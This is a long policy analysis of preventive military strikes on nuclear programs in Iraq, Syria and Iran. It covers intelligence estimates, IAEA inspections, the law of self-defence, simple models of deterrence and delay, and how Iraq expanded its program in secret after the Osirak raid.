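Israel said nothing publicly after the raid because it hoped to avoid a war. Psychologists advising its army expected Assad to let the attack pass if nobody humiliated him in public. Israeli officials called this a "zone of denial". They briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders to make no public statements, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief Russia. Assad said that Israel had hit an unused military building, and he did not retaliate.

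The secrecy also kept outsiders from judging the evidence. In February 2008 the investigative journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that there was no sign of nuclear activity at the site (EBSCO, *Israeli Air Raid on Syria, September 6, 2007*, 2021). American officials, who knew otherwise, did not brief Congress and the IAEA in detail until that April. By then Syria had blown up what remained of the building (on 10 October 2007) and buried the debris. The White House (2008) took the cover-up as further evidence that the reactor had no peaceful purpose.

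Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, complained that governments had withheld the information about Al Kibar from his inspectors when they could have used it, and that Israel's attack had undermined verification. If the United States or Israel had gone to the IAEA in the spring of 2007, inspectors could have demanded to see the building while it was intact. Syria might have refused, but other governments could have weighed that refusal as evidence. Israel officially acknowledged the raid only in March 2018.

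### What inspectors established later

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site for one day in June 2008. They found particles of man-made uranium, which Syria attributed to Israel's bombs. They later also reported graphite, which slows down neutrons in the type of reactor the building resembled. Syria then stopped cooperating.

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Hibbs (2011) explains that Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, evaluated American intelligence and then looked for public data to confirm it before he agreed. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare the reactor and its design. Naharnet reports that the vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports that China and Russia voted against, and that several states questioned the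 grounds for referring the case to the Security Council. The joint process reached its qualified finding almost four years after Israel destroyed the building, and the Security Council took no action on it.

The inquiry stalled until 2024, the last year of Assad's rule, when inspectors took samples at three places connected with the reactor and found processed uranium at one of them. Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the IAEA unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 his government told the agency about a store of nuclear material that Assad had never declared (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

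In their report of 1 September 2026, the inspectors dropped the word "likely" and confirmed that the building was a reactor under construction (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). They also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, and established that Syria had made the fuel itself. The amount is about enough to fill a reactor of Yongbyon's size. Excavators at the site had uncovered cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs. *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that the agency linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities".

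These findings bear on Hayden's fourth judgment because his analysts could find neither a source of fuel nor a place to extract plutonium in 2007. Syria had the fuel, and it appears to have planned the extraction. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was almost complete and of a type very efficient at producing material for weapons. The findings support Israel's reading of the photographs, although inspectors have not reported a warhead design and the full extent of North Korea's help remains unknown.

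The strike on Al Kibar left tonnes of reactor fuel uninspected in Syria for nearly nineteen years. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel bombed the entrances to one storage site after Assad fell and threatened to bomb it again. When Israeli monitors saw movement there, they suspected that the new government was trying to reach the material, perhaps with Turkey's help. The United States asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA, which reached an agreement with Syria. Israel's threat may have made all sides act faster, although an American official said that Israel had never been on the verge of attacking. Inspectors counted the uranium and put it under seal.

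On 9 September 2026 the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Britain's delegate, Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, called the outcome proof that the joint system can settle even very old cases when states cooperate. Syria cooperated only after a change of regime.

### Accusations on weaker evidence

Israel's accusation against Syria turned out to be right, and the evidence was unusually good. Its case against Iraq in 1981 rested much more on a prediction that Iraq would secretly irradiate uranium to make plutonium, or expel the inspectors once it had what it needed. Iraq had joined the NPT and declared the Osirak reactor, and IAEA inspectors had found no breach. Roger Richter, who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, told the United States Senate that safeguards might well miss such a scheme. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the damaged reactor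 in 1982, thought it poorly suited to making bomb material. Israel's own chief of military intelligence had opposed the raid.

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 followed a false accusation. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, partly because Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that some analysts thought were suitable for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the secret estimate with the version the government published, which left out the bureau's extensive dissent and a box stating how confident the agencies were in each judgment.

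IAEA inspectors were in Iraq at the time, and on 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began less than two weeks later, without the new authorization that the United States and Britain had sought from the Council. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

Hayden calls the estimate an honest mistake, "a clean swing and a miss", and rejects the charge that politicians ordered it. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) blames the Bush administration for exaggerating and distorting the intelligence. On either account, the inspectors on the ground were right, not the government that went to war. This is an extreme form of the unilateralist's curse, because the war went ahead even though most of the Council was unpersuaded. The error also helps explain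 why Bush in 2007 demanded from his agencies a certainty about Syria that he had not demanded about Iraq.

Iran in June 2025 was different again, because nobody disputed that it had enriched uranium to 60%, which the IAEA had measured. The dispute was about what Iran meant to do. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the United States Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that her agencies believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader had not authorized one. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on 13 June that Iran had recently taken steps towards making a weapon and could have one within months. When asked about Gabbard's assessment a few days later, President Donald Trump said he did not care what she had said.

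The IAEA Board's finding of 12 June did not settle whether force was justified. It concerned Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, mostly connected with work that had ended in the early 2000s. After the attack began, Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The attack came a day after Trump's 60-day deadline for a deal with Iran expired, so its timing may have had as much to do with diplomacy as with anything inspectors had found.

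Evidence about intentions can also change quickly. In the summer of 2007, Hayden recalls, American agencies were about to reaffirm that Iran was determined to get a nuclear weapon when new information suggested that it had stopped designing warheads. They reversed that part of the estimate. A government that has already bombed based on the old estimate cannot undo the strike.

### The law on striking first

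Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other. The Security Council can authorize an exception, and Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A treaty violation alone does not fall under either exception. The injured parties may suspend trade or some of their own obligations to the violator, but they may not bomb it. A state that strikes without the Council's authorization therefore has to argue that it is defending itself.

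The classic test for self-defence comes from the *Caroline* affair. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted this standard and insisted that it had met it. Olmert, by contrast, had six months before the strike on Al Kibar, and his cabinet spent much of that time deliberating.

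The best legal case for the strikes starts from the UN Charter's description of self-defense as an "inherent" right. On this reading, the Charter preserved an older right to act before an attack occurs. Diplomats signed the Charter three weeks before the first nuclear test, and they can hardly have meant a small country to wait for a nuclear attack that it might not survive. Defenders of early action add that imminence should depend on when the last chance to act will pass. A state may not be able to bomb a reactor safely once it is fueled, or bomb the reactor's owner at all once the owner has a nuclear weapon. Israel can also argue that it was already in conflict with all three countries. Iraq never signed an armistice after the 1948 war, and Iran and Israel had fired missiles at each other in 2024.

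The "last chance" argument conflicts with the plain wording of Article 51. In a 2005 judgment on Uganda's war in Congo, the International Court of Justice held that the article does not let a state use force to protect its perceived security interests beyond the limits it sets. The argument also changes what has to be imminent, from the enemy's attack to the loss of an opportunity to strike. Almost any state could use this argument. Israel's Arab neighbours could have used it in the 1960s to justify bombing the reactor at Dimona, where Israel is widely believed to have made the plutonium for its own nuclear weapons.

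In 2004, a panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response was proportionate. The panel said that a government with good evidence of a more distant danger should take it to the Security Council, because allowing one state to act alone would allow all of them to. Most international lawyers hold something close to this view, and few think it permits a strike on a reactor that has never run. Its practical weakness is that vetoes in the Council had led some governments to consider force in the first place.

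### Condemnation, silence and a split

Governments reacted differently to the three attacks. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for Resolution 487, which strongly condemned Israel's attack on Osirak as a clear violation of the Charter and a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system. The resolution called on Israel to refrain from any such attack in future and to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, and it considered Iraq entitled to redress. The Council imposed no penalty, and Israel has never opened Dimona to the agency's inspectors.

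Prime Minister Menachem Begin answered critics of the Osirak strike by promising that Israel would again use force to stop an enemy from developing weapons of mass destruction to use against it. This policy is now called the Begin doctrine.

Few governments protested Israel's 2007 strike on Al Kibar. North Korea did, but the Arab governments that had denounced the Osirak raid mostly kept quiet, and the Security Council took no action. This muted response is weak evidence that the law had loosened, though some writers read it that way. Customary international law develops from what states do and the legal reasons they give for it, and Israel gave none. Other governments had no legal argument to accept or reject, and many did not yet know what Israel had hit.

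The 2025 attacks on Iran were public, and governments openly disagreed about them. The United States reported its strikes to the Security Council as collective self-defence under Article 51. Russia, China and many Arab and Muslim states condemned the attacks as unlawful, while the leaders of the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Council adopted no resolution. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for all of us, an unusually frank statement of second-order free riding, in which states benefit from enforcement that they leave to others. The countries that condemned the attacks did not see themselves as free riders, because they did not want the strikes to happen.

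### Sanctions after the bombs

Governments punished Iran again within about three months of the end of the bombing, which suggests that the strikes had not replaced joint enforcement. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause, which gave 30 days' notice, and the old UN sanctions returned at the end of September. These forbid Iran to enrich uranium, restrict its trade in arms and missile technology, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies.

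The bombing was at most part of the reason for this. The three governments had threatened to use the clause before the attack, and they had to act before it expired in October 2025. Their legal basis was that Iran had not kept to the 2015 deal, a failure Iran blamed on the American withdrawal in 2018.

The attack changed what the Europeans had to ask for. Berenji notes that Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the war, which left no inspectors in the country. The three governments offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Before 13 June, the inspectors had known where that uranium was. Murphy reports that in September 2026 the agency was still telling its members it had been unable to track the material for more than a year.

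Other states still had to enforce the rules after the strikes. The strikes left part of the problem in place, and the joint system lost the inspections it needed to judge whether Iran was complying. They also gave Iran a grievance, because it could tell undecided governments that it was being punished for breaking rules after two nuclear-armed states had bombed it. Defenders of the strikes can correctly reply that sanctions alone had not stopped Iran from reaching 60% enrichment. But strikes and sanctions served different purposes, and the sanctions became harder to monitor after the strikes.

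### A judge outside the treaty

Israel has never joined the NPT. It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but Makovsky cites an International Institute for Strategic Studies estimate that it has up to 200 warheads. Critics therefore don't regard its strikes as enforcement. Brookings' *Iran the Lesson of September 6* describes the 2007 raid as a sign that Israel intends to keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons in the Middle East for as long as it can.

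Israeli officials reject the comparison between their arsenal and a Syrian one, pointing to Syria's support for Hezbollah and the Palestinian group Hamas. Israel's arsenal also does not breach the NPT, because Israel never joined the treaty, whereas Syria had joined and promised not to build a bomb. But a state that has stayed out of a treaty has no special standing to enforce it, and Israel has chosen its targets by whether an enemy might get the bomb, not by whether a state broke the rules. It bombed Osirak without any finding of a breach.

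The reply is that enforcement still deters violations when it is selective. A government thinking about building a secret reactor within Israel's reach has to consider the strike on Al Kibar, whatever Israel's motives were, and the other parties to the NPT benefit if that government decides not to build one.

This is right as far as it goes, but the threat of punishment deters a violation only if a state can avoid the punishment by complying. The expected penalty for breaking the rule is

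(chance of attack if it violates − chance of attack if it complies) × loss from an attack

Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm to a state, and the penalty for violating is the extra harm a state can expect if it violates rather than complies. If the striker attacks half of all violators and never attacks a state that complies, the penalty is 50. If false alarms and general hostility give a complying state a 30% chance of being attacked, the penalty falls to 20. The striker attacks violators as often as before, but complying now protects a state much less. The strike on Osirak, which inspectors were visiting, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, years after it had given up its nuclear program, both raise the chance of attack for a complying state. A friend of the striker is unlikely to be attacked whether it complies or not, so its penalty for violating is close to zero.

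## What bombing destroys and how much time it buys

Bombing seldom ends a nuclear program for good, because a government can rebuild what it loses. A strike usually only delays the program. The delay is the extra time the violator needs to reach its goal, compared with what would have happened without the strike. If the program would have stalled anyway for lack of money or interest, the strike causes no delay, even if it destroys every building.

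Delay is useful because circumstances can change in the meantime. In *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program*, published three months before the attack on Iran, Eisenstadt (2025) points out that Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria left time for events nobody could have foreseen. The 1991 Gulf War brought United Nations inspectors into Iraq, and the Syrian civil war eventually toppled Assad. A government cannot count on such luck, and Eisenstadt warns that if Israel and the United States bomb to gain time, they need a plan for using it.

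### One reactor or many sites

Iraq's nuclear plans in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on one reactor. A reactor takes years to build and cannot be moved, and a few aircraft can destroy it in a minute or two. Eisenstadt estimates that replacing one, or switching to uranium enrichment as Iraq did, takes at least five to seven years.

Iran had chosen enrichment, which is easier to spread across several sites. Its plants used centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter U-235 separates from the rest. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that three plants held over 20,000 of them before the war. A country that has made that many centrifuges can make more, and Eisenstadt thought a few hundred advanced ones might be enough for a small secret plant. He expected Iran to recover a significant enrichment capability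 within a year or two of an attack if it hurried, and sooner if centrifuges and enriched uranium survived.

Backup sites make a violator's program much more likely to survive, because the striker has to find and destroy every site that could keep it going. If a strike has a 0.8 chance of destroying a lone reactor, the program survives one time in five. If the program has six sites, any one of which could sustain it, and the striker knows about them all and has an independent 0.8 chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all six is 0.8^6, or 26%. The program then survives about three times in four.

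Other parts of a program have no backup, and a bomb needs all of them. Suppose three teams work at the same time. One is 4 months from having enough enriched uranium, another is 6 months from being able to shape uranium metal, and the third is 10 months from a working bomb design. The bomb will be ready in 10 months, when the slowest team finishes. A strike that sets the uranium team back by 5 months doesn't delay the bomb, because that team will still finish in 9. The same setback to the design team would delay the bomb by 5 months, to 15.

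Engineers who survive a raid take what they know to the next site, which is one reason to attack people as well as buildings. A team also depends on skills that nobody has written down. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thought the deaths of Iran's leading scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

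### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel began its attack in the early hours of 13 June, with about 200 fighter aircraft in the first waves, according to *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, a reconstruction from public sources by the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The strikes killed Iran's three most senior military officials and several key scientists, and hit air defences, missile forces and nuclear sites. At Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment complex, they destroyed an above-ground plant that was enriching uranium to 60% and cut power to the underground halls. At Isfahan they damaged four facilities, including one that prepared uranium for enrichment and another that processed enriched uranium metal.

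Over the next week Israel attacked Iran's means of rebuilding. Its aircraft hit centrifuge workshops at Karaj, Tehran and Isfahan. They also bombed the headquarters of the defence research organization that had succeeded Iran's pre-2004 nuclear weapons program, apparently on three nights. On 19 June they struck the unfinished reactor at Arak, which might have given Iran a route to plutonium. Israel counted about 1,500 sorties and 900 targets in the whole campaign. Many of the targets were missile launchers and the air defences that protected them, not nuclear sites.

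Israel had not yet damaged the enrichment halls at Fordow, which lie deep inside a mountain and were Iran's main source of uranium enriched to 60%. The institute judges that even Israel's most powerful bombs could not reach them. The United States had a 30,000-pound bomb made for such targets, and the aircraft to carry it. On 22 June, seven American B-2 bombers dropped twelve of these bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, while a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. The attack lasted 25 minutes. Israel bombed the access routes to Fordow the next day, and killed another scientist in northern Iran hours before the ceasefire of 24 June.

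| Site | Purpose | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Iran's largest enrichment complex | Above-ground plant destroyed; extensive damage to the underground halls |
| Fordow | Main source of 60% uranium | Probably very severe, judging by satellite pictures |
| Isfahan | Uranium processing and storage | More than 20 structures damaged or destroyed; tunnel entrances hit, contents unknown |
| Karaj and Tehran | Centrifuge parts | Two buildings destroyed at Karaj, one hit in Tehran |
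| Arak | Unfinished reactor and heavy-water plant | Reactor dome breached; heavy-water plant out of operation |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025 | Unknown |

The new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how poorly outsiders can judge the damage. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is inside the tunnels at Isfahan. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but inspectors have not been able to check.

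### The willing state and the able state

In June 2025, Israel was the government most determined to stop Iran, but it could not reach the deepest nuclear site alone. It needed the United States, which could reach the site but had less to fear from an Iranian bomb.

Suppose Israel values each year of delay at 5 units and the United States at 1. Each has a 0.8 chance of success and would lose 6 units by attacking alone. An Israeli strike would leave Fordow running and cause only one year of delay, so Israel expects to gain 0.8 × 1 × 5 = 4 units. An American strike could cause three years of delay, but the United States expects to gain only 0.8 × 3 × 1 = 2.4. Both gains are smaller than the 6-unit loss, so under the strike condition neither country attacks alone, even though the American strike would bring them a combined expected gain of 14.4 units.

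Suppose Israel thinks the United States will join with probability *r* if Israel goes first. Israel's expected delay rises to 1 + 2r years and its expected gain to 4 × (1 + 2r), which exceeds the 6 it would lose by attacking when *r* is above 0.25. Once Israel has attacked, joining adds two years of delay, worth 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 1.6 to the United States. If Israel has broken Iran's air defences and lowered the American loss in a raid from 6 to 1, the United States gains by joining.

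The numbers are invented, but the order of events fits the formula. Israel attacked first and quickly gained control of the air, and American bombers struck on the tenth day. Eisenstadt had suggested in March that President Trump "likes to win big" and might join an Israeli strike that promised quick benefits. Trump may have had reasons outside the formula, and Israel might have attacked even if it had been sure of fighting alone.

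The United States therefore had more control over this attack than over the raid on Al Kibar, because it could have left Fordow standing. But that control was weak, because Israel could start the war without American bombs, and once it had, refusing to help meant leaving a dangerous attack unfinished. A state that is willing to strike but can't destroy the target alone can draw in one that can by attacking first. The second state must then decide in the middle of a war, with little time to examine the evidence.

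### Why 60% is close to 90%

On the day the bombing started, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The IAEA reported in June 2026 that inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The agency treats 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, allowing for losses in manufacturing. At 60%, the stock contained about 265 kg of U-235 (0.6 × 440.9), enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

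Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% U-235 takes a small fraction of the work needed to get from natural uranium to 90%. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are U-235. If a plant keeps all 7, it has to remove about 988 of the other 993 to reach 60%, and then only 4 more to reach 90%.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work, which depends on how much uranium a plant processes and how thoroughly it separates the isotopes. The shares in the table are for a plant whose waste contains 0.3% U-235 at every step.

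| Enrichment | Atoms left from 1,000 of natural uranium | Share of the work to reach 90% | Iran's stock on 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 71% | 6,024.4 kg |
| 20% | 35 | 90% | 184.1 kg |
| 60% | 12 | 98% | 440.9 kg |
| 90% | 8 | 100% | None known |

Uranium enriched to 60% needs only about 2% of the total enrichment work to reach weapons grade, so a plant that starts with it needs about a fortieth of the capacity of one that starts with natural uranium to produce the same amount of weapons-grade material in the same time. Destroying nearly all of Iran's 20,000 centrifuges could therefore set it back much less than one would expect from the damage, if it kept the 60% uranium and a few hundred working machines.

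Iran probably kept its uranium enriched to 60%. On 13 June 2025, during the attack, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The Financial Express reported that in February 2026 the agency said for the first time where some of the 60% uranium had been, naming the tunnels at Isfahan. The agency believes about half of the stock was there. ThePrint reports that the IAEA and Western governments think most of the 60% uranium is intact.

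Nobody outside Iran can confirm this. PBS notes that inspectors should verify such material every month under the agency's guidelines, but Iran has not let them see it since the war. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* on 19 November 2026 that the highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for. Satellite pictures have shown regular traffic at the tunnel entrance, which might mean Iran was moving the uranium, guarding it or clearing rubble.

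### Estimates with different finishing lines

The first estimates appeared within days of the American attack and differed by years. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, thought the strikes had set Iran back only a few months. President Trump had said the strikes "completely and fully obliterated" the program. MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) adds that military officials had shared the early assessment with select senators. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the assessment as preliminary and low-confidence, and a week later the Pentagon's spokesman put the setback at one to two years.

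According to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Arab News citing people familiar with the assessments, American agencies thought before June 2025 that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year.

| Date | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Set back a few months |
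| 25 June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Ability to build nuclear weapons set back many years |
| 25 June 2025 | John Ratcliffe, CIA director | Key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| Late June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | Some enrichment could restart within months |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon | Set back one to two years |
| May 2026 | American intelligence, via Arab News | Nine months to a year from a decision to a bomb |

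Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure the time to different goals. Grossi meant restarting a few groups of centrifuges, while Ratcliffe meant rebuilding major facilities. A country could do the first in months, take years to do the second, and build a bomb at some point in between. The Israeli commission's "many years" is harder to defend as an estimate of the time to a first bomb, because the commission also assumed that Iran could not reach its nuclear material.

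The figures from May 2026 imply that the strikes lengthened Iran's path to a bomb by roughly three to nine months. The low end assumes Iran went from six months away to nine, and the high end assumes it went from three to twelve. The midpoints of the before and after estimates are six months apart, which is close to the Defense Intelligence Agency's first guess and well short of what the Pentagon said in public. In the earlier example, a strike was worthwhile only if it caused more than a year and a half of delay. A government with those values would have regretted a six-month delay but might have been satisfied with two years, so whether the attack looks wise can depend on which estimate is used.

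Later official statements have not settled the matter. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told the Senate in written testimony that the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, according to *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (Arab News). But in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told a House committee on 19 March that Iran had been trying to recover from "severe damage" and still intended to rebuild. The two accounts are consistent only if recovering meant something short of restoring enrichment, such as clearing and securing the sites.

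Israeli experts have also become more cautious than their government was in 2025. At a July discussion reported in Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026), Avner Vilan, a former senior security official, described damage to Iran's main enrichment plants and to parts of its weapons work. He said Iran still had the uranium, some centrifuges, the expertise and a new underground site too deep for conventional bunker-busting bombs. The nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai told Cohen in November that the strikes had significantly delayed the program but that Iran could rebuild (*The threat from Isfahan*, 2026).

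### Damage and delay

Strikes delay a bomb only if the government is already working toward one. American agencies had said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. If they were right, the strikes only increased the time Iran would need if it ever chose to build one.

Israelis who know the subject disagree about what Iran would have done if Israel had not bombed it. At the July discussion, Danny Citrinowicz, who once headed the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, said that anyone who claimed Iran had been about to launch a nuclear bomb at Tel Aviv had "no connection to reality". Vilan replied that Iran had come "too close for comfort". They could agree about the physical damage and still disagree about how long the strikes delayed Iran, because the delay depends on what Iran would have done without them.

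Waiting to see whether Iran builds a bomb cannot settle the argument either. If Iran had started building one the day after the ceasefire, the estimated nine months to a year would have ended between March and June 2026. In May, American intelligence still put a bomb about a year away if Iran's leaders decided to build one. They may have held back because of the damage, because they feared another attack, or because they had never decided to build a bomb. The delay would be a direct result of the destruction only in the first case.

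The strongest argument for the strikes is that they reduced the number of bombs Iran could build later. In the four weeks before the war, Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew by 32.3 kg, a rate that would have produced enough for another weapon about every five weeks. At that rate, Iran would have added more than 600 kg by November 2026, enough for about 15 more weapons. Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, calls the strikes a major gamble that upended a dangerous status quo in which the stock kept growing. Iran might have stopped on its own or under a new deal, and without inspections nobody can be certain that it is not enriching now. But if the known plants are as badly damaged as they appear, the strikes did more to limit the size of a future arsenal than to delay the first bomb.

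The damage can also make the next strike easier. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that Iran has lost much of its air defence and is less able to defend its nuclear sites, so a rush for a bomb would be riskier. That risk would lengthen the delay for as long as Israel or the United States was watching closely and willing to attack again. It would not help much against a site that their bombs could not reach.

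When the two countries went to war with Iran again in February 2026, American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb did not change. American forces concentrated on conventional military targets, and the uranium was probably too far underground to bomb. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material. American officials considered sending soldiers to seize the stockpile at Isfahan, and negotiators tried to get Iran to give it up.

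Iraq's experience in 1991 suggests why removal would do more than further bombing. An American-led air campaign hit Iraq's nuclear program for weeks, but much of its equipment survived and its scientists kept their knowledge. UN inspectors then searched for what the bombs had missed and dismantled it. Iraq had to accept the inspections because it had lost the war and the Security Council had made them a term of the ceasefire.

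## How the attacked state responds

A state that loses a reactor to a strike but is not defeated in a war can give up its nuclear program, rebuild it openly or rebuild it in secret. It can also stop short of building a weapon while keeping inspectors out, so that other governments have to guess how far it has got. How long the strike delays a weapon depends heavily on this choice, and the attacker has to act before knowing what it will be.

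Syria came closest to giving up its nuclear program. It buried the remains of Al Kibar and kept the fuel, but there is no public evidence that it started another reactor. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, suggests in *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* (Arms Control Association, 2012) that a strike can end a program if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Iraq in 1981 had trained physicists and oil money, and its response to the Osirak strike is still the main evidence in the debate over whether strikes work.

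### The reactor near Baghdad

Iraq got its first reactor from the Soviet Union in 1968 and signed the NPT a year later. By 1971 it was considering nuclear weapons because it feared that Israel had them. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Iraq then asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold it Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

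The CIA estimated that Osirak could make 1 kg of plutonium a year, Iraq's own scientists 2 kg, France 4 kg and Israel 8 kg. A bomb takes several kilograms. At the rate Israel estimated, Iraq could have had enough for a bomb in about a year, but the Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years was more likely.

All these estimates assumed that nobody would notice Iraq making the plutonium. Under the contract, IAEA inspectors would visit regularly, cameras would monitor the core, and French staff would help run the reactor until 1989. Reiter calculates that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up extra fuel, which only France could supply and had promised to withhold if Iraq misused the reactor. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006), adds that Iraq had not begun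 to build a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium.

Iraq's response to an earlier air raid gave those who distrusted the safeguards one good piece of evidence. In September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War and nine months before Israel's attack, Iranian aircraft bombed the Osirak complex. They hit only secondary buildings, but Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for several months, arguing that the site was unsafe. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed with the fuel and that the agency later accounted for all of it, but Iraq had still used the raid as an excuse to suspend inspections.

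Israel first asked France to cancel the sale of the Osirak reactor to Iraq, then leaked warnings about the reactor to the press. In April 1979, its agents bombed the reactor core in a French warehouse, damaging but not destroying it. Israel presumably also killed three scientists working on the project. None of this stopped construction. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun operating. Fields reports in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died.

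### A larger program out of sight

Iraq first hoped to rebuild Osirak openly, and Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay. But within six months France had decided that a new reactor would get only low-enriched fuel unsuited to bombs, and it eventually declined to rebuild the reactor.

By then Saddam had secretly started a second effort. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom his government had jailed before the raid. Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded him not to leave the NPT. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said. IAEA inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked on enrichment elsewhere. Some of that work took place in other buildings of the same complex. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that this made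 the staff uneasy because they remembered the raid.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011), the fullest study of Iraq's decision, draws on Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion, including interviews with Jafar and his colleagues. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Before the raid, the Iraqi effort had no steady political direction and no proper budget. In an explanation quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, she says the raid gave a group of ambitious scientists the chance to persuade Saddam, whose interest in nuclear weapons had come and gone, that he needed a real program.

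Reiter supplies the figures for staff and money.

| | Before the raid | After the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 400 scientists | 7,000 scientists |
| Money | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Route to a bomb | Plutonium from a French-built reactor | Mainly uranium enrichment |
| Outside checks | IAEA inspectors and French technicians | None on the secret work |

The program plainly grew a great deal, but the exact multiple is uncertain. By the table's figures, the staff grew more than seventeenfold and the budget twenty-fivefold, whereas Sullivan of the Modern War Institute puts both increases at tenfold. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear "scientists and technicians", according to exportcontrols.info. If the table's later staff figure includes technicians and the earlier one does not, the table exaggerates the growth. Reiter also does not say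 what period the budget figures cover.

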